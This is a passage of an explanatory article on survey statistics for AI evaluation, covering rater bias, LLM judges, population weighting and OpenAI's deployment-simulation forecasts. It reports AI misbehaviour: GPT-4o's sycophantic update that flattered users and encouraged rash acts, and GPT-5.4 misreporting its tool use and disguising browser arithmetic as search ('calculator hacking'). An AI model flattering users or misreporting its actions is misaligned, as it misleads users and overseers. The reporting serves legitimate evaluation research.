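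The researchers then trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout and tested each resulting model on labels from all five. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive posts) of 77.2%, while the other four scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the five models scored between 68.1% and 70.4%, with the single-screen model in the middle. Layout therefore had a modest effect on these models, and the experiment can't show which layout is right because nobody has the true labels.

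Raters labelled fewer posts as offensive when they judged offensive language in a second pass through the posts, and Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines fatigue more directly. Three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches, and their runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. The trend was clear for two of the three, and their longest runs came in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but developers who store the order of the ratings can easily check run length as a warning sign.

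Earlier items can also change the standard a rater applies to later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order. Random ordering makes such effects differ between raters, so they tend to cancel out in the average, though individual scores remain noisy. Random ordering can't correct for a layout that affects all raters in the same way.

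### Raters who answer with a language model

Some paid participants now have a language model write their answers. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) surveyed 250 participants in the United States with approval rates above 98% about drones and privacy. The survey page recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted at least ten words of outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who said they had used AI.

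| Platform and version | Participants | Suspected of using a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. The request not to use AI may have worked, but a drop from four people in 50 to none is not statistically significant. Disabling copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced the use of language models without improving the data. With these disabled, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had tampered with the page.

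Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a language model, so all these rates are estimates. Pasted text may come from someone's own notes, and a person who retyped a model's answer would go undetected. Xu and Malkin still recommend allowing pasting and recording it, because it is the best available clue to model use.

Open questions with a personal answer also helped. In the four versions that allowed pasting, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with one of the other 153 participants. The suspected users were also more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. But 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the others came from Prolific, so differences between the platforms' workers may explain some of these results.

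When a worker pastes in an answer written by a language model, the resulting error is partly a coverage problem. If the target population is people, the answer comes from outside it, as in overcoverage, and the worker's own opinion is missing. Suppose 30% of people but only 10% of model-written answers ask drone operators to delete their data. If models write 8% of the answers, the survey will underestimate support for deletion by 1.6 percentage points. If they write 83.7%, it will underestimate support by 16.7 points. Weighting by age or sex would not remove this error, because the answer is recorded with the worker's demographic details but does not give the worker's opinion.

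Checking agreement between raters could make it harder to notice that they are using language models. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the answers suspected of coming from language models resembled one another more than the other answers did, so a pool of raters who relied on these models might look unusually reliable.

In February 2026 Xu and Malkin also tested three AI agents that can fill in a web page on their own. They ran each agent 30 times on each of three versions of the survey: an ordinary one, one with a request for human answers only, and one with pasting disabled. Gemini refused every time. Claude completed the ordinary survey 17 times and Perplexity's agent 21 times. With the request added, Claude never completed the survey and Perplexity's agent did so seven times. Disabling pasting stopped Perplexity's agent but not Claude, which completed that version 18 times. The request is easy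 to add, though newer agents may respond to it differently.

### Variance from judges and wording

A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge avoids tired workers but has to choose a judge, the wording of its instructions and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Leaving out temperature and repeated runs, Messing puts the variance of an average over N test items, M judges and V wordings at roughly

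a/N + b/M + c/(N × M) + d/V + e/(V × M)

Here a is the variance between items, b is the variance between judges, and d is the variance between wordings. The term c measures how much judges differ on particular items, and e measures how much they differ in their reactions to a change of wording. Only the terms with N in the denominator shrink as the developer adds items.

When a panel of three judges scored 141 responses to AILuminate safety prompts, the judge term b/M made up 43.8% of the variance and differences between items made up 20.8%. Judges' disagreements about particular items contributed 16.7%, and their different reactions to wording contributed 12.4%. Wording by itself added less than 0.5%, and temperature added almost nothing. Even with unlimited items, at least 56% of the variance would remain, so the standard error would fall by no more than a quarter. Doubling the panel to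 six judges would reduce the standard error by about a fifth, if the new judges varied as much as the old ones.

These shares are specific to one test, so Messing recommends a pilot. The developer estimates the five terms from the pilot's results and uses the formula to predict the error of untried designs. For AILuminate, Messing compared 360 designs with the usual one of 141 items, one judge and one wording. Using fewer items and more judges reduced the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Using three judges and three wordings reduced it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeated runs cost 120 times as much as the usual design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

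The same method led to a different recommendation for MMLU, which needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best use of a budget was to add every available question before varying the wording. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The result of a pilot therefore depends on which wordings the developer accepts as equivalent.

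Messing compared LLM judges with people's votes on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches. When judges scored each response from 1 to 5, averaging across three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they chose directly between the two responses, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but not biases they share, such as a preference for long answers.

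### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

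The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response.

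One possible cause is that the people who click are self-selected. If flattered users clicked thumbs up more readily than other satisfied users, the signal would have overstated how many people liked flattery. OpenAI doesn't report click rates or compare clickers with other users, so we can't tell from its account whether this happened. The trial before launch offers a little evidence that selection was not the whole cause. It measured usage patterns, which cover people who never click, as well as clicks and side-by-side choices, but OpenAI doesn't say which of these measures were favourable.

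Alternatively, the clicks may have accurately recorded whether users liked the replies, when the aim was to measure whether the replies were good for them. A user who is told that a rash decision is brave may sincerely approve of the reply and regret the decision a month later. In that case, feedback from every user on every reply would still have rewarded flattery. This explanation fits the account best, since users liked a model that OpenAI judged to be bad for them, and the company says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. But OpenAI published no data on how users fared afterwards, so the claim of harm rests on its own judgement of the replies.

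OpenAI emphasizes the weight given to clicks. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The three explanations can work together. Suppose training gives each reply a reward of (1 − w) × quality + w × approval, where w is the weight on clicks. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 5 and 8. The honest reply gets 8 − 2w and the flattering one 5 + 3w, so the flattering reply gets the higher reward only if w is above 0.6. If self-selected clicks inflate its approval score to 9, that threshold falls to 0.5.

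Lowering the weight prevents the damage in this example, but it doesn't make approval a better measure of benefit. OpenAI could have separated the causes by retraining the model without the clicks, asking a random sample of users for ratings, and asking the same users again weeks later. It published no such comparison and called its explanation an early assessment. Its account therefore supports the explanation that a poor measure was given too much weight, but doesn't establish whether self-selection also contributed.

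OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also considered an extra trial phase for volunteers to give direct feedback. Volunteers may well notice faults that the standard tests miss, but they are another opt-in sample, and their immediate approval would have the same weakness as the clicks.

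## Weighting raters to match a population

Even if every rating is accurate, a pool with too many young raters gives young people's preferences too much influence. A company can try to correct this after collection by weighting, which means counting some raters' answers more than others'.

### Post-stratification

Suppose 1,000 raters compare Model A with Model B.

| Age | Raters | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight | Prefer Model A |
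|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 600 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 35–54 | 300 | 30% | 33% | 1.1 | 50% |
| 55 and over | 100 | 10% | 37% | 3.7 | 35% |

Without weights, Model A wins with 54.5%. Post-stratification takes three steps:

1. Divide the raters into groups, called cells, by characteristics that the company knows for both the raters and the population.
2. Divide each cell's share of the population by its share of the pool. The result is the weight of every rater in that cell.
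3. Multiply each answer by the rater's weight and take the average.

The weighted result is 0.3 × 60% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.37 × 35% = 47.5%, so Model A now loses. The arithmetic is the same as for a stratified sample, but nobody chose the raters at random within each cell.

The method also works for prompts. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions in many personal styles and discarded rewrites that lost information. The remaining questions could have been easier or harder than the originals, so the researchers weighted them to restore the original mix of difficulty.

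#### What the weights cost

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, because a few people supply much of the result. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 600 × 0.25 + 300 × 1.21 + 100 × 13.69 = 1,882. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,882, or about 531 raters. The margin of error rises from 3.1 to about 4.2 percentage points, so the weighted interval runs from roughly 43% to 52%. The company can't be confident that either model is ahead, although Model A appeared to win clearly before weighting.

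Survey researchers often cap large weights to regain some precision. Capping the older raters' weight at 2 would raise the effective sample size to about 755. But people aged 55 and over would count for 24% of the total instead of 37%, and the estimate would move to 50%.

Kish's formula measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes. It would give 531 even if the 100 older raters were unrepresentative of people their age.

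### When weighting works

Weighting removes the bias only if, within each cell, the people who rated have the same preferences on average as the people who didn't. In other words, the missing ratings must be missing at random within each cell.

Suppose 80 of the 100 older raters have university degrees, but only about 30% of older people in the population do. Among the older raters, 30% of graduates and 55% of the others prefer Model A. If those rates hold in the population, about 48% of older people prefer Model A, compared with 35% of older raters in the pool. If education makes no difference to preferences in the two younger groups, Model A's true share is 52.1%.

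Weighting by age has therefore made the estimate worse. It moved the figure from 54.5%, which was 2.4 points too high, to 47.5%, which is more than 4 points too low and puts the wrong model ahead. The pool contained too few older people, and those it did contain were unusually likely to prefer Model B. In the raw figure, these two errors partly cancelled out. Weighting by age corrected the shortage by counting each older person more, which magnified the effect of their unusual preference for Model B.

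### Raking

The company could also weight by education, but post-stratification would then require the population share of every combination of age and education. The company may know only the totals for each characteristic, which are all that raking needs. South Korea's polling rules allow both methods for election polls.

Suppose that 58% of the raters have degrees, compared with 40% of the population. Raking goes as follows:

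1. Weight the raters by age, as before. The older raters, who are mostly graduates, now count for more, so graduates make up 66.6% of the weighted pool.
2. Multiply every graduate's weight by 40 ÷ 66.6 and everyone else's by 60 ÷ 33.4. Education now matches the population, but people aged 55 and over have fallen from 37% to 31%.
3. Adjust for age again, then for education, and continue until both match.

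| Group | Raters | Weighted count after raking | Actual count per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34, degree | 300 | 70 | 140 |
| 18–34, no degree | 300 | 230 | 160 |
| 35–54, degree | 200 | 126 | 150 |
| 35–54, no degree | 100 | 204 | 180 |
| 55 and over, degree | 80 | 204 | 110 |
| 55 and over, no degree | 20 | 166 | 260 |

The totals for age and education are now right, but the combinations are not. Graduates are most common among older people in the pool but least common among older people in the population, and raking preserves the pool's pattern. The estimate of 49.8% for Model A is closer to the true 52.1% but still on the wrong side of 50%. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), which applied raking to panels of AI-simulated respondents, likewise warns that raking can't make up for missing evidence about combinations.

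If the company did know the combinations, it could post-stratify on all six groups and get 52.1%. But each of the 20 older raters without a degree would have a weight of 13, and the effective sample size would fall to about 243, compared with 386 after raking. Weighting can't correct for a cell with no raters, just as it can't correct for a missing kind of prompt.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

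Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, is designed for populations with many small cells. It replaces each cell's raw average with a prediction:

1. Find the population count for every combination of characteristics.
2. Fit a regression that predicts preferences from those characteristics. As in the Fay–Herriot method, each cell's estimate is a compromise between its own raters' answers and the regression's prediction, which statisticians call partial pooling.
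3. Predict the preference in every cell, including any that has no raters.
4. Average the predictions, weighting each by its population count.

In the example, 11 of the 20 older raters without degrees (55%) prefer Model A, with a standard error of 11 points. Suppose the regression predicts 40% for this cell, and true cell averages typically lie 8 points from the regression. The compromise puts about a third of the weight on the raters' own answers and gives 45%. If the other five cells keep their raw averages, the overall estimate is 49.5%.

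Partial pooling moved this estimate away from the truth because the 20 raters happened to be typical of their group. Samples that small often aren't typical, and a company can't tell from 20 answers whether its sample is. Across many cells, partially pooled estimates are usually more accurate than the raw averages. But MRP, like the simpler methods, depends on raters resembling the rest of their group. If older people without degrees who join rating platforms differ from those who don't, the regression estimates the preferences of those who join.

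### The 2024 election poll

Elections are one of the few cases where researchers can later check a weighted or matched sample against the whole population. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) did this for the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults conducted around the 2024 presidential election. Its researchers drew a target sample of adults from a large government survey, then matched each one with the most similar available respondent from the polling company YouGov, using characteristics such as gender and race. Matching gives the sample roughly the right make-up before weighting.

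The matched sample still underestimated support for Donald Trump in every state. The typical error (root mean squared) in his state vote shares was 13 percentage points, compared with 5 for Kamala Harris.

Some of the 13-point error may come from how the percentages were calculated rather than from who answered. About 13% of respondents chose "other", "not sure" or "won't vote", and the raw percentages include them, while official vote shares leave out non-voters. If these people were spread evenly, a candidate with half the vote would appear to have about 43%. But including them should have lowered Harris's figure as much as Trump's. The error in Trump's share was still 11 points among likely voters, and his share remained consistently too low even when Chooi counted every "not sure" as a vote for him.

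Chooi used Meng's identity to calculate that each state's sample estimated Trump's share about as accurately as a random sample of between 12 and 27 people. Pennsylvania's 2,503 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 18. To match a random sample of 1,000, the survey would have needed about 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania alone.

The study's final weights removed the bias, but they used the actual election result, so no pollster could have had them before the election. Chooi didn't test ordinary demographic weights on top of the matching. Those weights would probably have changed little, since matching had already balanced the sample on many of the same characteristics.

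Chooi also corrected the raw figures by assuming that Trump voters were as under-represented as they had been in the 2016 survey, which reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5. This correction works only if the bias stays similar from one election to the next. A company with a rater pool has no election results to measure its past errors against, so it would need another check, such as ratings from a random sample of its users.

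### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, one of the largest attempts to weight ratings of AI models to a population. The three researchers, who all work at Prolific, used the platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and picked a winner or called a tie. The study covered 28 models.

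#### The comparison model

HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry method that Chatbot Arena uses. Each AI model has an overall strength, plus an adjustment for each demographic group. For a 60-year-old white Republican, the statistical model combines the adjustments for people aged 55 and over, white people and Republicans. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless there are consistent differences in the data between, say, age groups. HUMAINE then averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population.

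This method weights age, ethnicity and politics separately, unlike full MRP, which Prolific had used in a pilot with 514 Americans. Separate weights are enough if the adjustments for each trait simply add together, because a model's average strength then doesn't depend on how the traits are combined. The method would go wrong if, for example, age affected Republicans' preferences differently from Democrats'.

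Petrova and colleagues looked for such effects in how often people declared a tie. Combinations of characteristics explained from 7% (age and politics in the US) to 50% (politics and ethnicity in the UK) of the variation between groups. Some of the British groups were very small, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26 observations, so chance probably inflates the upper figure. The check is also indirect, because two groups could declare ties equally often and still prefer opposite models.

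#### What differed between groups

A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's magistral-medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

Chance accounts for some of this movement, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect the figures for ethnicity and politics at least as much, since those categories divide the same raters into as many groups or more. So the larger figure for age is good evidence that age matters more than ethnicity or politics, at least for these models.

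The top position was less sensitive to the mix of raters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), an earlier account of the project, says that demographic differences weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. With a poorly balanced pool of raters, a company choosing between the leader and the rest would have reached the same answer, but a company choosing between two models in the middle might not have.

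#### The population figures for politics

The HUMAINE paper says its population weights for age, ethnicity and politics come from census data. But neither country's census collects data on which party people support. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2018) notes the same gap in the American Community Survey, a large government survey that researchers often use for weighting. A general help page from Prolific says the company uses census data and national polls to set the proportions for its representative samples. HUMAINE's political weights may therefore come from polls, but the paper doesn't name any.

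This matters for anyone trying to reproduce the ranking, because polls have errors and party support can change within months. It probably matters less for the ranking itself, since political groups differed little. Some raters have no party recorded in the public data, and the statistical model sets their political adjustment to zero.

#### An opt-in pool with a commercial owner

Prolific sells access to raters, and Sinha (2025), writing for the company, says leading AI laboratories use its participants to evaluate models. Prolific therefore benefits from a finding that companies need demographically varied raters. It has published the data, so others can recalculate the results, but doing so can't show whether the raters were typical of their groups. Prolific acknowledges in its description of the dataset that self-selection may have biased it.

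*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares answers to the same questions about AI, collected in late 2024 from 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 on panels run by Ipsos and other companies. Even after weighting to the census, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample. Before weighting, 64% of the Prolific participants said they had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the others.

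The Ipsos sample also came from online panels with quotas, so it isn't a reliable benchmark for measuring Prolific's error. But the two samples can't both be accurate, and neither demographics nor experience with AI reliably explained the gap between them. The survey asked about attitudes, and people who disagree about AI rights may still agree about which of two recipes is clearer. Still, someone who talks to chatbots every week could easily want different things from them than someone of the same age, ethnicity and party who has never used one.

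### Replicating labels before training

Weights can also change what a model learns. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the labels of under-represented raters before training. The method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant and rounds the results to whole numbers of copies.

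Doubling the age weights of 0.5, 1.1 and 3.7 and rounding the results gives one copy of each young rater's labels, two of each middle-aged rater's and seven of each older rater's. The groups then make up 32%, 32% and 37% of the training data, close to the population's 30%, 33% and 37%. The seven copies contain no more information than the original, so the training data still reflect only 100 older people.

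Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR by simulation, using the 3,000 Twitter posts from the earlier experiment on task layout. For each post, they took the share of 12 real raters who had called it offensive. They then imagined a population in which half the people were less likely than this to call a post offensive and half were more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They drew simulated labels for four training sets:

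| Training set | Labels per post from less sensitive raters | Labels per post from more sensitive raters |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on each set and measured its calibration, meaning how close its predicted probability for a post was to the share of real raters who had called it offensive. Calibration worsened for the models trained on unbalanced sets as the two kinds of rater disagreed more. The PAIR model stayed about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative labels.

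PAIR made little difference to F1, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no decisions, partly because the imbalance changes few of those decisions. If the two kinds of rater each differ from the average by 20 points, the larger unbalanced set understates the share who find a post offensive by about 10 points. That changes the majority verdict only on posts with a true share between 50% and 60%.

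For hate speech, which raters reported much less often, PAIR did not clearly help on the full set of posts, but it seemed to help on posts where raters were closely divided.

All weighting depends on the raters present from a group being similar to those missing from it, and the simulation also guaranteed this. The three labels from more sensitive raters came from the same distribution as the missing ones, so copying them was bound to restore the right balance on average. The experiment shows that training can make use of such a correction, but it can't show whether the few older or less educated people in a real pool are good substitutes for those who never joined.

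### A weighted average is also a voting rule

Weighting estimates how many people prefer each option. Letting the larger number win is a separate decision, and survey statistics doesn't justify it.

Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot should answer certain questions with charts instead of text. Among sighted users, who make up 90% of all users, 60% prefer charts. The other 10% are blind and can't use charts, so they all prefer text. A perfectly weighted survey would show a 54% majority for charts.

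Now suppose that a sighted user gains one point from getting their preferred format and loses one from getting the other, while a blind user who gets a chart loses 20. For every 100 users, switching to charts means that the sighted users who prefer them gain 54 points in total, the other sighted users lose 36, and the blind users lose 200. The survey measured the majority preference correctly, but following it does far more harm than good. Better sampling wouldn't help, because the votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses.

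The company could ask how strongly people feel, but people may exaggerate, and one person's 20 points may not mean the same as another's. Majority rule gives everyone an equal say and keeps the company from deciding who has the most at stake. That is a reasonable defence of majority rule when people have roughly equal stakes, but here they clearly don't.

Often the company doesn't need a single winner and could offer charts to those who want them and text to everyone else. An average of 54% hides what the company most needs to know, which is that one group unanimously rejects charts. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) takes a related approach, treating disagreement between users as useful information for training and evaluation.

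### When the group weights are uncertain

The result can also depend on the exact population shares, so a company that knows only roughly how old its users are might not know which model they prefer. On the original age figures, with 35-to-54-year-olds fixed at 33%, Model A wins only if people aged 55 and over make up less than about 27% of the population.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability of being chosen, so that a model drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least half the time against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If Model 1 beats Model 2, Model 2 beats Model 3 and Model 3 beats Model 1, the lottery divides the probability among them.

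Ordinary maximal lotteries are very sensitive to group weights. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking users prefer Model 1 to both rivals and Model 2 to Model 3, while Spanish-speaking users have the circular preferences just described. Within each group, every preference is 80% to 20%. If English speakers are 51% of users, the lottery gives Model 1 all the probability, but if they are 49%, Model 1 and Model 3 each get about half.

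The researchers' robust lottery allows the group weights to vary within a chosen range and maximizes the lowest win rate that could result. In the example, if the weights could take any value, the lottery would choose Model 1 two-thirds of the time and Model 2 one-third. It would then win at least 40% of the time against any rival in either language group, whereas Model 1 alone would win only 20% against Model 3 among Spanish speakers.

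Khalaf and colleagues tried this on votes from Chatbot Arena, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put nearly all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its weight over several models and did better in the worst-served language group. Grouping HUMAINE's raters by ethnicity gave a similar result. In both cases, the best-served groups did slightly worse under the robust lottery.

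The guarantee can never exceed 50%, because a rival could always be an identical lottery. The method also produces a set of good models instead of a ranking, so a company that needs to know which model came fourth would need another method. It protects only the groups that someone has defined and recorded. The Chatbot Arena data identified voters only by language, so a lottery based on that data could not specifically protect older users.

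A robust lottery also doesn't account for what people have at stake. In the chart example, if the company treats blind users as a separate group and allows for any group weights, the lottery chooses text five times in six. It would choose text just as often if the 10% merely disliked the charts' colours, provided they all voted the same way.

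## Generalising from evaluation samples to deployment

AI developers can check an evaluation much as pollsters check a forecast after an election. They estimate a model's failure rate before launch, record the estimate and compare it with real traffic a few weeks later. The estimate is a good forecast if five premises hold:

1. **The target is defined.** The developer has named the population, the unit and the kind of failure, such as the share of next month's replies that contain hate speech.
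2. **The frame covers the target.** The source of the test prompts includes every kind of use in the target, or the model fails equally often on the uses it leaves out.
3. **Selection is known or ignorable.** The developer knows each prompt's chance of selection, or that chance is unrelated to failure after adjusting for recorded characteristics.
4. **The test measures what deployment would show.** The model replies as it would to real users, and the grader labels the replies correctly.
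5. **Use stays stable.** People send the new model much the same prompts as they sent the old one.

If all five premises hold, the weighted failure rate in the sample differs from the future rate only by chance. Public benchmarks usually violate the second and third. A random sample of last month's traffic can satisfy the first three and still give a bad forecast, because the last two concern the test itself and the future.

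### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that puts these premises to the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Discard the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
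3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known kinds.
4. Have a grader, here the model GPT-5 Thinking, label every reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast, which the developer then freezes.
5. After launch, run the same grader on real traffic and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hate speech and inventing web search results. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models.

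Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers filed the first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the launch. They then improved the simulation and filed a revised set on 20 April, after the launch but a day before they first looked at the real rates.

### The population behind the forecasts

Williams and colleagues excluded several kinds of traffic:

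- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats and conversations by OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version
- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments

They also studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer. The target population is therefore these models' replies, in ChatGPT conversations without files, to users who share their data. For GPT-5.4, it covers only 7 to 21 days after launch.

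This narrow definition satisfies the first premise and mostly satisfies the second. A claim about all of OpenAI's traffic would also need the excluded share of traffic and the difference in failure rates between excluded and included traffic, because its bias would be the product of the two. The paper gives neither figure. The difference could be large for some failures. For example, a model summarising an attached report can invent the report's contents, which it can't do in a plain chat.

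The third premise is the method's main strength, since every eligible message has the same chance of selection. The method measures rates per message, and rates per conversation would be higher. For example, GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done in about 0.2% of replies. If such failures were independent, about 4% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

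Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI builds from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across the three launches, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

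Three of the six wrong predictions by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, Challenging Prompts is right in 7 of 10 cases and the method it is compared with in 9 of 10. That makes the gap much less impressive, although a test that can't detect rare failures has a real weakness.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate is 10. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for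 repeating the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

The simulation did not clearly beat repeating the old rates on other measures either. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
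| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score measures how improbable the real counts would be under each forecast, so common kinds of misbehaviour dominate it. The simulation's success on lying about tools and its failure on fabricated facts almost cancel out. Its largest relative error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation underestimated the rate 21-fold, predicting that the problem would almost disappear when it actually tripled.

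Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't identify those 11 cases until after launch, and selecting them puts the old rates at a disadvantage, because using an old rate as the forecast assumes no change. Before launch, a developer can only select cases where the simulation's forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those cases.

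A fairer way to predict whether a rate will rise or fall is to compare simulations of the old and new models, because errors common to both cancel out. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which predicted almost no change. Comparing the GPT-5.4 forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have suggested a large fall. GPT-5.4's real rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, at 63.4.

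The method can also find failures that nobody was looking for. The only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in this traffic was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, and simulating that launch would have revealed it. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the conclusion depends on their assumption that the automated search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

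### Simulated environments and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product (the fourth premise) or because people's prompts have changed (the fifth). Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after launch.

Suppose the forecast rate of some failure, based on GPT-5.2's traffic, is 10 per 100,000. The simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own traffic is 20, and the real rate is 60. The new prompts account for a factor of 2 and the simulated environment for a factor of 3, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 6. The two errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

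In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

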